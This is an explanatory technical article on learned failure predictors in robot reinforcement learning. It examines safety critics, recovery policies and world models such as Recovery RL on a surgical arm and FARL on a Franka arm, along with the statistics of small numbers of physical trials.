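# Learned failure predictors in reinforcement learning on physical robot arms and legged robots

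## What a learned failure predictor does during robot training

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes in the robot's state (joint angles, body tilt, perhaps a camera image) and outputs an action, such as a target position for each joint. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that engineers define to measure progress on the task, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. To find better actions, the algorithm has to try some whose outcomes it cannot yet predict. This is called exploration, and in practice it means adding randomness to the robot's actions. On a physical robot, some of those random actions end in a fall, a collision or a broken object. A learned failure predictor is a second model that estimates whether such a failure is coming, early enough to intervene. Researchers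 have built failure predictors for robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids.

A fall in simulation has almost no consequences, and most simulators do not even model the damage that rough contact would cause (*OopsieVerse*, 2026). But real full-scale humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kg, and according to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one uncontrolled fall can destroy sensors, ruin actuators and put the whole machine out of action. Damage can also build up slowly, as when the walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) wore holes in its feet while learning. And when an arm knocks over a carton of milk, a person has to wipe up and set out a new carton (a reset) before the robot can continue learning.

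So most training happens in simulation first. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would take months of continuous running on a real robot. But simulators are imperfect, so some learning still has to happen on the real robot. *Robotic World Model* (2025) rehearsed this last stage only in simulation, where the policy caused more than 20 collisions on average.

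### Reward under a limit on failure

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, write the goal as a constrained optimisation problem. Among all policies π whose risk of failure stays at or below a limit ε, find the one with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{t}\, c_t\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

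Here r is the reward at step t, and c is the failure label, 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. The discount factors γ and γ_risk lie between 0 and 1 and make later rewards and failures count for less. An episode (one attempt at the task) ends at the first failure, so the second sum has at most one nonzero term. When γ_risk is 1, the expected value of that sum is the probability of failing.

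A smaller γ_risk reduces how far ahead the predictor can warn of a failure. On their physical arm, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.55 and the risk limit ε to 0.05. A failure that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, which is barely over the limit. One that is six steps away scores 0.028 and does not trigger an alarm. The two settings therefore determine how early an alarm can come, even from a perfect predictor, as well as how much risk is acceptable. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) limit the range explicitly by cutting the sum off after a fixed number of steps.

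The limit also allows some failures. With no discounting, a policy that fails in 5 percent of episodes satisfies a limit of 0.05. Li and colleagues trained their real arm for 50 episodes on each task, and such a policy would fail two or three times in that many episodes.

### One control step

The true risk in the formula is unknown, so the robot uses an estimate. One common failure predictor is the safety critic, which learns the discounted chance of future failure from recorded experience. In the experiment by Thananjeyan and colleagues, a surgical robot arm had to bring its tip to a target without touching red obstacles. At each step, the task policy takes the camera image and proposes a small movement. The safety critic takes the same image and the proposed movement and returns a score. If the score is at or below ε, the trigger lets the arm make the movement. Otherwise, the arm makes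 a different movement supplied by the recovery policy. The robot then records what happened, including the failure label, and the learning algorithm updates the models before the next step. Control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals scores low enough.

When the recovery policy acts, the task policy can be trained on either the action it proposed or the action the robot carried out. Thananjeyan and colleagues pair the outcome with the proposed action, so that the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, their simulated robot rarely completed its task. Li and colleagues instead train the task policy on the recovery action that the arm carried out.

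Other systems handle this step differently. Many fall predictors for humanoids score only the robot's recent states and not the proposed action, so they cannot reject a single bad action in an otherwise safe state. The handover can also be one-way. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid that has abandoned a flip does not go back to it. The replacement can also be a hand-coded fallback, such as a stop, instead of a learned policy.

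### Switching and penalties

An algorithm can also use a failure predictor only as a penalty during training, maximising reward minus λ times the predicted risk, where λ sets how much risk matters. This pushes the task policy towards safer actions, but nothing checks an action before the motors carry it out. In the Lagrangian version, the algorithm raises λ while the risk is above the limit and lowers it when the risk is below. A cruder version needs no predictor and subtracts a fixed amount of reward for every violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues included it as a comparison because of its "surprising efficacy and simplicity".

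The argument against penalties is that one policy has to serve two conflicting goals, and the result depends heavily on the penalty weight λ. Ju and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid doing a front flip. With no protection, the robot's head hit the ground in 27.7 percent of episodes. Training a single policy with a damage penalty reduced this to 24.0 percent at the best weight they tried. Their switching system reduced it to 1.6 percent, and completed 59.6 percent of flips against 61.9 percent for the penalised policy. They tested only one motion in simulation and built the baselines themselves, but the difference in head contact is large.

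Penalties have the advantage of teaching the task policy itself to avoid risky actions. A switching system can leave the task policy as likely to take those actions as before, and dependent on the predictor at every step. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), a simulation study, combines the two approaches. Its safety critic filters out risky actions and also penalises the policy for proposing them.

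### How protection fails

When a robot protected by a failure predictor fails anyway, there are four possible explanations. In a missed failure, the predictor never raised an alarm. A late alarm came when no available action could prevent the failure. In a failed recovery, the alarm came in time but the replacement behaviour did not save the robot. With a wrong failure label, the signal that marks failures fired when nothing had gone wrong, or did not fire when something had.

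*Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* (2023) notes that the minimum lead time needed between alarm and fall depends on the recovery method and the robot's dynamics. This dependence also makes it hard, on hardware, to tell a late alarm from a failed recovery. In simulation, Ju and colleagues can reload the exact state and try each behaviour from it, which is impossible with a real robot in mid-air. Thananjeyan and colleagues count late alarms as recovery errors.

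Wrong labels affect both the predictor, which learns from them, and the study's results, which use them to count violations. On the surgical arm, a trained neural network produced the collision labels, so they include any errors that network makes. Li and colleagues count any contact between a pushed object and a wall as breakage, which is easy to detect but assumes that every contact does harm. Falls are hard to label because no sharp instant separates a stumble from a fall. Meng and colleagues left the ambiguous stretch before impact out of the training data. In simulation, this cut false alarms from 0.35 to 0.06 percent of stable states and lengthened the lead time from 0.18 to 0.41 seconds.

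A total count of violations does not show whether the predictor or the recovery policy failed. In an invented example, robots A and B each come close to failure 100 times during training, and each has 10 violations. Robot A's predictor gives no alarm on 10 of the approaches, and its recovery policy works on the other 90. Robot B's predictor gives a timely alarm all 100 times, but its recovery policy fails on 10 of them. Robot A needs training data from the states its predictor missed, or a lower alarm threshold, because even a perfect recovery policy would leave its total at 10. Robot B needs a better recovery policy, because its predictor already gives a timely alarm on every approach.

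Thananjeyan and colleagues found patterns like those of both Robot A and Robot B in a single study, using the same algorithm. In a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others, 95 to 98 percent of violations occurred while the recovery policy was in control, as with Robot B. On the physical arm, every violation occurred while the task policy was in control, as with Robot A. Ju and colleagues tested only the recovery side on their real humanoid by triggering the handover manually. The abort policy brought the robot back to its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective-fall policy shielded its head and hands in 12 of 16.

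### The price of false alarms

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. With each false alarm, the robot loses some task progress and some experience the policy could have learned from. If the alarms cluster around states that the task requires, the robot may never learn the task. Srinivasan and colleagues saw a mild form of this in simulation, where a robot hand with a safety critic dropped a cube less often than a hand without one but was worse at rotating the cube. On a humanoid, a false alarm can be worse than a lost attempt, because it can trigger a protective fall when the robot would have stayed upright.

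Predictors that warn earlier tend to give more false alarms. When Meng and colleagues trained their predictor to classify the last 0.4 seconds before impact as falling, instead of the last 0.1, lead time in simulation rose from 0.29 to 0.70 seconds and the false-alarm rate from 0.04 to 0.16 percent.

Those percentages are not directly comparable, because studies count different things. Meng and colleagues count individual states, and their predictor runs 50 times a second, so a rate of 0.06 percent means about one misclassified state for every 33 seconds of stable movement. Errors probably come in bursts, and the test data came from deliberately disturbed walking, so the error rate should be lower in ordinary walking. Ju and colleagues instead count episodes, and allow false alarms in at most 1 percent of stable ones. On hardware, false alarms are also hard to identify, because once the recovery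 policy has taken over, nobody can see whether the task policy would have coped.

### What zero or three failures can show

Physical trials are slow, wear out the robot, and usually require someone to reset the scene. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three robots, which is a lot for this field but still only three runs per experiment. Thananjeyan and colleagues also ran each method three times on their arm. In simulation, Li and colleagues trained for a million steps per task and counted roughly 900 to 3,400 failed episodes even with protection switched on, but they ran only 50 episodes on their real arm. For comparison, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real trials.

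Even a small number of observed failures can set an upper limit on the failure rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for medical trials, and the same argument applies to robot trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit is the p at which that chance drops to 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials this is close to 3/n, the "rule of three". The same binomial reasoning gives a limit of roughly 7.8/n for three failures when n is large.

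| Trials | Upper limit after 0 failures | Upper limit after 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 61% |
| 20 | 14% | 34% |
| 50 | 6% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 8% |

These limits are one-sided, and two-sided intervals are a little wider. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) calculates a two-sided lower limit of 83.2 percent on the true success rate.

The number of trials relevant to an error rate is often smaller than the total reported. Ju and colleagues tested their predictor on 13 real side flips, and it classified all of them correctly. They say this bounds the false-alarm rate "only loosely". Only the eight successful flips could have produced a false alarm, so the upper limit on that rate is 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. The other five flips failed, so at the same confidence level the rate of missed failures could be as high as 45 percent. Meng and colleagues report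 zero false positives when they pushed their real humanoid, but they don't say how many pushes there were, so an upper limit can't be calculated.

Comparisons between methods provide even weaker evidence. Suppose one method has no failures in 50 trials and another has three in 50. If the two were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either method, and all three would come from the second about one time in eight.

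All of this assumes independent trials, but robot trials are often correlated. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation. Training adds another, because the policy changes between episode 1 and episode 50 and visits different states. The unit of counting also matters. On the real arm, Li and colleagues counted failing state-action pairs rather than failed episodes, so one collision that lasts several steps can be counted several times.

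## Safety critics that hand control to a recovery policy on a robot arm

Recovery RL, the algorithm used in the surgical-arm experiment, combines a safety critic with a separate policy trained only to reduce risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2020 and published it in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in July 2021. Later systems, including the one Li and colleagues built for their arm in 2026, follow the same design.

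The safety critic came from SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues. At each step, SQRL draws several candidate actions from the task policy, discards those that the critic scores above the threshold, and picks one of the rest. If every candidate scores too high, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. This works as long as the task policy sometimes proposes a safe action. But if the target is behind an obstacle, the task policy may propose only movements towards the obstacle, and even the lowest-scoring candidate may hit it. Recovery RL avoids this problem by taking the replacement action from a separate recovery policy, which SQRL doesn't have.

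Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL only in simulation, where a four-legged robot fell about 5 percent of the time while learning to run faster, roughly a third as often as without the critic. They also proved that filtering keeps the discounted chance of failure below the threshold, but the proof relies on three assumptions that are not guaranteed on a real robot: that the critic is exact, that its training data cover every state and action the robot later encounters, and that a safe action is always available.

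### How the critic learns

The critic learns from a Bellman equation, which defines the score of one step in terms of the score of the next:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here s is the state, a is the action and c is the failure label. If the robot has failed, c is 1, the second term is zero and the score is 1. Otherwise, the score is the average score of the next step multiplied by the discount. With the surgical arm's discount of 0.55, a state in which the arm touches an obstacle scores 1, an action that leads directly to that state scores 0.55, and the action before that scores 0.30 if the collision is already certain. A failure therefore also raises the scores of the actions that led to it, and the critic can learn from single transitions (a state, the action, the next state and the label) instead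 of whole episodes.

In practice the critic is a neural network trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the right-hand side of the equation. A slowly updated copy of the network computes the right-hand side to keep learning stable. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two such networks and use the higher of the two scores, so that errors tend to overestimate the risk of failure.

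The next action in the equation can come from either the task policy or the recovery policy, so the score estimates how risky an action is when the recovery policy may take over afterwards. If the recovery policy can reliably prevent a failure from the next state, even a bold action should get a low score. A score that is correct for one pair of policies may be wrong for another, and both policies change during training.

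### Staging failures before training

A critic that starts with no data needs examples of collisions to learn about them. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore collect failures on purpose, before the task policy starts to learn. On the surgical arm, they started the tip at random positions and guided it towards the nearest obstacle, without requiring it to reach a target. This gave them 6,000 transitions, of which 649, or 11 percent, contained collisions. Staged failures can also be gentler than accidental ones. For example, their preprint describes tipping a glass over slowly instead of knocking it off a table.

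Thananjeyan and colleagues tested how much this data matters by removing parts of the system in the simulated block-extraction task. Performance fell sharply without pretraining, but much less when they kept pretraining and stopped updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards. They normally used 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained violations, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. If the proportion stayed the same, those 1,000 contained only about 18 violations. So most of the protection in this task came from a fairly small set of staged failures. The team did not repeat these tests on the arm.

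The violation totals for training exclude the staged collisions. This exclusion is fair to the comparison methods that use a critic, because they received the same data. But a learner with no critic needs no staged collisions, and a full count of contacts would add them to Recovery RL's total.

### Training the recovery policy and the task policy

For each recorded state, the algorithm adjusts the recovery policy so that its action gets a lower risk estimate from the critic. The policy adds no randomness to its actions because Thananjeyan and colleagues did not want it to explore widely.

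They also built a planning version, which uses a learned model of the robot's motion to predict the results of many action sequences and picks the one with the lowest total risk. In simulated block extraction, the planning version did much better, and they suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. The physical arm ran only the simpler version, in which the critic both triggered the handover and provided the recovery policy's whole training signal. The recovery policy could therefore move towards areas that the critic wrongly scored as safe.

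The task policy learns only from the task reward, but relabelling replaced actions still teaches it to avoid danger. If it proposes moving straight through an obstacle to the target and the recovery policy moves the arm backwards instead, the task policy's training data pair the forward movement with the result of moving backwards. That result earns little reward, so over time the task policy proposes other actions. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot carried out, because they need to learn the results of real movements.

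Thananjeyan and colleagues describe this change in a simulated maze on their project page. Early in training, the task policy keeps heading for the walls and the recovery policy keeps pulling the robot back. By the end, the robot reaches the goal with very few interventions. They describe a similar change on the surgical arm, where the task policy learns to go around the obstacles. This weakens the objection that switching leaves a task policy as unsafe as before. However, the task policy learns to avoid whatever triggers the recovery policy, including any safe area that the critic wrongly scores as dangerous.

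### The tests on the surgical arm

The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot. Its arms are expensive and delicate, and they move imprecisely because they are driven by cables. The tip started from one of two positions and had to come within 2 mm of the target. The obstacles were 3D-printed. The policies received only an overhead colour image, reduced to 48 by 64 pixels. The camera could also measure depth, but Thananjeyan and colleagues did not use it because colour images were much faster to capture.

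The neural network that labelled collisions used the arm's motor currents and joint positions. The motors draw a different current when the arm pushes against something, so the currents can reveal contact that the camera does not show clearly. Thananjeyan and colleagues give no error rate for this network. A false collision label would train the critic to score free space as dangerous, and a missed collision would train it to score contact as safe. The network seems most likely to miss light contact, which changes the current least. Since every method used the same labels, these errors probably affect the totals more than the comparison between methods.

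Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained learner and with a Lagrangian method that used the same critic as a penalty. During training, Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than either. The unconstrained learner never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions. The paper shows the totals for each run only as curves.

In its main result, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations three times more efficiently than the next best method, measured as the number of successes plus one divided by the number of violations plus one. Adding one avoids division by zero, but the ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. In a hypothetical run with 20 successes, the first violation would cut the ratio from 21 to 10.5. A threefold advantage can also come from either fewer violations or more successes. A method with 59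 successes and 3 violations has a ratio of 15, which would fall to 5 if it had either 11 violations or only 19 successes. The threefold figure alone therefore does not show how many collisions the recovery policy prevented.

The arm experiment compared Recovery RL with only two other methods, so "next best" there means the better of those two. In simulation, Recovery RL also beat SQRL and the fixed reward penalty, but the arm experiment included neither, so it doesn't show that a recovery policy beats a simple penalty on hardware. Each method also had only three runs, which is very few. Even if all three Recovery RL runs had beaten all three runs of another method, that would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two methods were equally good.

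In a second task on the same arm, the tip had to reach a target without entering a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. Nothing in the image marked the zone, so the critic had to learn where it was from labelled examples. The labels came from the arm's own estimate of its position, without a neural network, though slack and friction in the cables can make that estimate slightly wrong. Pretraining used 10,000 transitions, which took about three hours to collect. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the two alternatives.

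The forbidden-zone task was the only physical task in the 2020 preprint, where Thananjeyan and colleagues reported a twelvefold advantage on the same ratio. The journal version moves this task to the supplement and reports the threefold advantage for the obstacle task. Both tasks used the same robot, but the advantage was four times as large on the forbidden-zone task.

### Who was in control when the arm collided

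The table below gives the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was in control, as reported in the supplement by Thananjeyan and colleagues. The shares are for the simpler recovery policy, the kind the arm used. The third column, calculated from their settings, gives the greatest distance at which an inevitable failure would still trigger recovery if the critic were exact.

| Task | Setting | Alarm range for a certain failure | Violations during recovery |
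|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from position | Simulation | 2 steps | 83% |
| Maze, from images | Simulation | 5 steps | 72% |
| Block extraction | Simulation | 4 steps | 95% |
| Block extraction with a moving obstacle | Simulation | 6 steps | 55% |
| Obstacle avoidance, from images | Surgical arm | 5 steps | 0% |

In the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already active when a violation happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues emphasize this pattern in the main text and call it encouraging, because if the critic can predict a failure that the recovery policy can't prevent, the robot could ask a human for help instead. On the physical arm, every collision happened under the task policy, so there was no alarm at that moment that could have prompted the robot to ask for help. In the caption of the supplementary table, they identify the quality of the critic as the bottleneck on this task.

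The arm also never collided while the recovery policy was in control, which is some evidence that the policy avoids collisions. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the policy took over near an obstacle, which the paper does not report.

The count assigns each failure to the policy in control when it happened, so it treats failures caused by late alarms as recovery errors. In block extraction, for example, some of the 95 percent may be cases where a block was already tipping over when the alarm came, too late for even a human to help. The simulated percentages therefore make the critic look better than it was.

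The same counting rule could make the critic look worse on the arm. After an alarm, the recovery policy might move the arm away, only for the task policy to regain control and hit the obstacle a few steps later. This would appear in the table as a collision under the task policy despite the earlier alarm, so the zero does not strictly prove that the critic missed every collision.

The zero is also uncertain because it comes from three runs and an unstated number of collisions. If there were 10 independent collisions, the true share during recovery could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. These shares can change a lot. In the image-based maze, the share with the simpler recovery policy rose from 19 percent in the preprint, which used three runs per method, to 72 percent in the journal version, which used ten. According to the journal table's caption, Recovery RL never violated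 the constraint in one of the navigation tasks, but the table lists a share of violations for that task. This inconsistency doesn't directly affect the entry for the arm, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on one number.

### What the five-step horizon explains

With the arm's discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05, recovery starts at most five steps before a collision that would otherwise be certain. Thananjeyan and colleagues do not give the arm's control rate, so the five steps cannot be converted into seconds.

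This limit can explain a late alarm but not a missing one. As the arm approaches a certain collision, the correct score rises from 0.05 at five steps to 0.55 at one step, which is eleven times the threshold, so an exact critic would raise an alarm before the collision. If five steps were too few to stop or turn, the arm would collide while the recovery policy was in control, but none of the arm's collisions happened that way. In the simulated maze, the alarm range was only two steps, yet 83 percent of violations happened during recovery. Steps differ in size between tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a short horizon doesn't have to produce the arm's pattern of collisions without an alarm.

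The discount and the threshold can explain some misses when collisions are uncertain. If an action has probability p of causing a collision k steps later, and there is no other risk, its correct score is p × 0.55ᵏ. A 50 percent chance of collision therefore triggers an alarm three steps ahead but not four. A 9 percent chance of collision on the next step scores 0.0495, which is too low to trigger an alarm. An arm that moves imprecisely could have some collisions of this kind, when its tip passes close to an obstacle and occasionally touches it.

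The threshold of 0.05 limits heavily discounted risk, so the risk over a whole episode can be much higher. If every step carries a 4.3 percent chance of collision, the correct score is just under 0.05 at every step and the task policy stays in control throughout, but the chance of a collision over ten steps is about 36 percent.

A longer horizon would also have drawbacks. To detect a collision that is certain to happen ten steps later with the same threshold, the discount would have to rise to about 0.74. When Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount too far in simulated navigation, high scores spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. Lowering the threshold to about 0.0025 would give the same horizon with the discount still at 0.55, but then a tiny error in the network's output would be enough to trigger recovery.

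### Why the critic may have missed collisions

Unless the collisions were just unlikely events, the critic must have given low scores to actions that should have had high ones. Wrong collision labels could produce the same pattern, because a false collision label in free space would count as a violation with no alarm before it. But in the preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues also report a zero for the forbidden-zone task, where no neural network produced the labels. The labelling network is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless errors in the position estimate had the same effect.

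The images are a more likely cause. On the arm, the critic had to judge small distances from a low-resolution overhead image without depth, while several simulated tasks provided exact positions. The simulated mazes may have had the same problem, since a smaller share of violations happened during recovery when the critic used images than when it used positions. But the difference is within the margin of error, and the two mazes had different walls.

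Gaps in the staged data could also matter, because the arm collected its pretraining collisions while heading for the nearest obstacle. A task policy heading for a target may brush the side of an obstacle at an angle that is rare in that data. The critic can fill such gaps as it keeps learning during training, but it may need a real collision to do so. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not test this on the arm. Recording the critic's scores just before each collision would help identify the cause. A score near zero before a direct hit would point to an error in the critic, while scores just below the threshold would suggest that the threshold was too high.

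In simulation, Li and colleagues saw more failures in all four of their tasks when they replaced their world model, which predicts a few steps ahead, with a Recovery RL-style critic.

Thananjeyan (2022) explains in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* that a robot's safety depends largely on how accurately it estimates risk, but an accurate estimate requires many examples of the failures the robot is supposed to avoid. Thananjeyan presents a method, MESA, that reuses failures from other environments. It trains a critic on recorded data from several environments with different dynamics, then adapts it with a small amount of data from the new environment. In simulation, MESA cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods, while task performance stayed about the same.

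## World models that predict manipulation failures a few steps ahead

A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A robot can feed each prediction back into the model to look several steps ahead before it moves, whereas the safety critic on the surgical arm turned an image and a proposed movement directly into a risk score. Li and colleagues use a world model as the failure predictor in Failure-Aware RL (FARL), which pretrains a task policy on demonstrations and then fine-tunes it on a real arm.

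### Rehearsing the next few steps

At each control step, the world model encodes the current observation as a list of numbers called a latent state. It predicts the latent state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to and decodes the result back into an observation. The task policy chooses its next action from that imagined observation, the model predicts again, and the cycle repeats for H steps. At every step, another output of the network estimates whether the robot has failed. The risk estimate is the discounted sum of those outputs:

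$$C_H=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,C_\theta(z_i,a_i)\Big],\quad z_t=h_\theta(s_t),\;\; a_i=\pi_{\text{task}}(S_\theta(z_i)),\;\; z_{i+1}=d_\theta(z_i,a_i)$$

Here h is the encoder, d predicts the next latent state z, S is the decoder, C estimates the failure label, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the task policy's actions. As in Recovery RL, the recovery policy takes over when C_H exceeds a limit, here called ε_safe.

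In an invented example, a three-step rehearsal has a discount of 0.9, and the model's failure estimates are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The score is 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 0.52. A two-step rehearsal would score only 0.08 because it would stop before the likely failure. Li and colleagues do not report their value of H. Their arm ran at about 5 steps per second, so each rehearsed step covers about 0.2 seconds.

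Each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate and looking further ahead is not necessarily better. Li and colleagues found that looking a short way ahead was enough to prevent many manipulation failures.

FARL's forecast assumes that the task policy stays in control for all H steps, whereas Recovery RL's critic accounts for a later switch to the recovery policy. FARL may therefore intervene in states where switching later would still have prevented the failure.

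During fine-tuning, FARL updates only the task policy and keeps the world model and the recovery policy frozen. Li and colleagues say they froze the recovery policy because failure data is scarce. FARL predicts failures by simulating the current policy in the world model, so its predictions reflect changes in the policy, whereas a frozen critic would keep scoring the old policy's behaviour. However, the world model's predictions of physics do not improve. If it fails to predict a collision, it is not updated afterwards and can make the same mistake in the next episode.

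### Staged failures and the operator's time

FARL needs three kinds of demonstration. It trains the task policy on examples of the task, the recovery policy on examples of escaping from danger, and the world model on the task examples and recordings of failures.

On the real arm, a person provided all the demonstrations by remote control. For the recovery examples, the operator waited until the robot was approaching a failure and then steered it away. For the failure examples, the operator drove the robot into failures that it seemed likely to run into by itself. Li and colleagues report 40 to 80 trajectories per task. Each kind of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes, so each task took 30 to 60 minutes. The training totals exclude the staged failures, and the time excludes any resets during training.

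In simulation, Li and colleagues generated failures by adding noise to the pretrained policy, which gave them between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions per task. Those failures should resemble the ones that exploration causes later. A human operator has to guess what the later failures will look like, and the team did not measure how accurate the guesses were.

Other work shows why a world model's training data needs to include failures. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested video world models on a physical Franka arm that picked up and placed a cup. They gave each model action sequences that had failed in reality and checked whether the predicted outcomes looked more like success or failure. After fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone, the model predicted a success-like outcome for 27 of 30 failing sequences. Adding recorded failures to the training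 data reduced this to 10 of 30 for one model and 12 of 30 for another. These models are much larger than FARL's and predict images, but the cause of the problem would apply to any world model trained mostly on successes.

The kind of failure also mattered. Xu and colleagues altered the actions partway through successful demonstrations and ran the altered versions to see which failed. In simulation, a model trained on these failures separated success from failure much better than one trained on the same number of failures from a policy acting on its own. The average difference between its scores for successful and failing actions was 0.124, compared with 0.014 for the other model. A likely reason is that the altered versions show two outcomes from the same starting point, so the model has to use the action to tell them apart. An operator staging failures for FARL could do something similar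 by starting from the same positions as the successful demonstrations.

### The three tasks on a Franka arm

Li and colleagues tested FARL on a Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with seven joints. A camera and an object detector tracked the objects' positions.

- In the fragile-push task, the arm pushed an object to a target behind a wall without letting it touch the wall.
- In the disturbed-push task, it pushed an object to a target while a person moved a decorative flower around at random as an obstacle.
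- In the soccer task, it kicked a ball towards a target on uneven turf, and the attempt failed if the ball rolled out of bounds.

The baseline was Uni-O4, the algorithm FARL builds on, without the failure predictor or the recovery policy. Both methods started from the same pretrained task policy and fine-tuned it for 50 episodes per task with the same amount of exploration noise. FARL had fewer failures on all three tasks, 73.1 percent fewer on average.

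Because this figure counts failing state-action pairs, it may differ from the reduction in failed episodes. If the unprotected arm had 10 collisions lasting four steps each and the protected arm had 5 lasting two steps each, the count would fall by 75 percent, from 40 to 10, while the number of collisions only halved. The figure could also understate the reduction in collisions if FARL mainly prevented brief contacts. The number of collisions matters more than their length to someone who has to replace a broken object.

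About a quarter of the failing pairs remained under FARL, and Li and colleagues do not say whether the task policy or the recovery policy was in control. The tasks suggest some causes. No model of the robot and its objects can foresee where a person will move the flower next. In the soccer task, the arm cannot affect the ball after kicking it, so an alarm has to come before the kick. Li and colleagues show on their project page that the ball takes an unpredictable path over the turf even when a script pushes it straight ahead, so some kicks that looked safe beforehand would still go out of bounds.

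### Did FARL also improve performance?

Li and colleagues report that FARL raised performance by 11.3 percent on average during training on the real arm. The table gives their average returns (total reward per episode) with standard deviations. The last column is calculated from them.

| Task | Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile push | Uni-O4 | 343 ± 121 | 369 ± 9 | 7.5% |
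| Fragile push | FARL | 350 ± 123 | 364 ± 14 | 3.9% |
| Disturbed push | Uni-O4 | 263 ± 130 | 308 ± 80 | 17.4% |
| Disturbed push | FARL | 321 ± 150 | 385 ± 87 | 19.6% |
| Soccer | Uni-O4 | 513 ± 143 | 616 ± 103 | 20.1% |
| Soccer | FARL | 579 ± 134 | 639 ± 92 | 10.4% |

FARL's gains on the three tasks average 11.3 percent, which matches the reported figure, so that figure compares FARL with its own starting point. By the same calculation, the unprotected method gained 15.0 percent. It improved more than FARL on two of the three tasks and finished slightly ahead on the fragile push.

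FARL also had a higher starting return on every task, which is odd because both methods began with the same policy. The difference may be due to chance, since the starting returns differ by at most 66 points and have standard deviations of 121 to 150. Or the recovery policy may already have been active when the team measured FARL's starting return. In that case, the higher start would be a real benefit of the recovery policy's protection, but not something the task policy had learned. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing how many test episodes went into each average.

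The table does support the weaker claim that protection did not noticeably reduce the final return on any task, so the recovery policy probably didn't interrupt the arm too often for it to learn.

### The simulated comparison with Recovery RL

Li and colleagues also built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks modified from the MetaWorld benchmark. In these tasks, a robot arm pushes or kicks objects, and some mistakes would need a person to fix. Compared with Uni-O4, FARL reduced the number of failed episodes by 43.6 percent on average and by 65.8 percent at best.

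Experiments on FailureBench replaced one part of FARL at a time. In one version, a critic like the one in Recovery RL replaced the world model as the failure predictor. In another, a planner replaced the learned recovery policy. The planner used the world model to predict the results of many action sequences and picked the best one that looked safe. The table shows the number of failed episodes in a million steps of simulated training and how much it varied between runs.

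| Simulated task | FARL | Recovery RL critic | Planner for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 1,112 ± 180 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 2,023 ± 280 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 3,753 ± 13 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 2,229 ± 727 |

In Bounded Soccer, the critic led to 92 percent more failures than the world model (1,687 against 878.67). A ball keeps rolling after the arm has acted, which may be why predicting its path helped most in this task. In Obstructed Push, where the arm has to avoid a vase, the difference was 14 percent, well within the variation between runs.

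The world model and the critic differ in more than whether they simulate future steps. The critic was a simple network, while the world model also learned to predict rewards and task values, which Li and colleagues included to improve its internal representation. They do not say whether the critic kept learning during fine-tuning, as it does in Recovery RL. They also do not report how often each version intervened, so the world model may just have triggered more interventions. FARL's higher final returns are some evidence against that explanation, because constant false alarms would normally reduce task performance.

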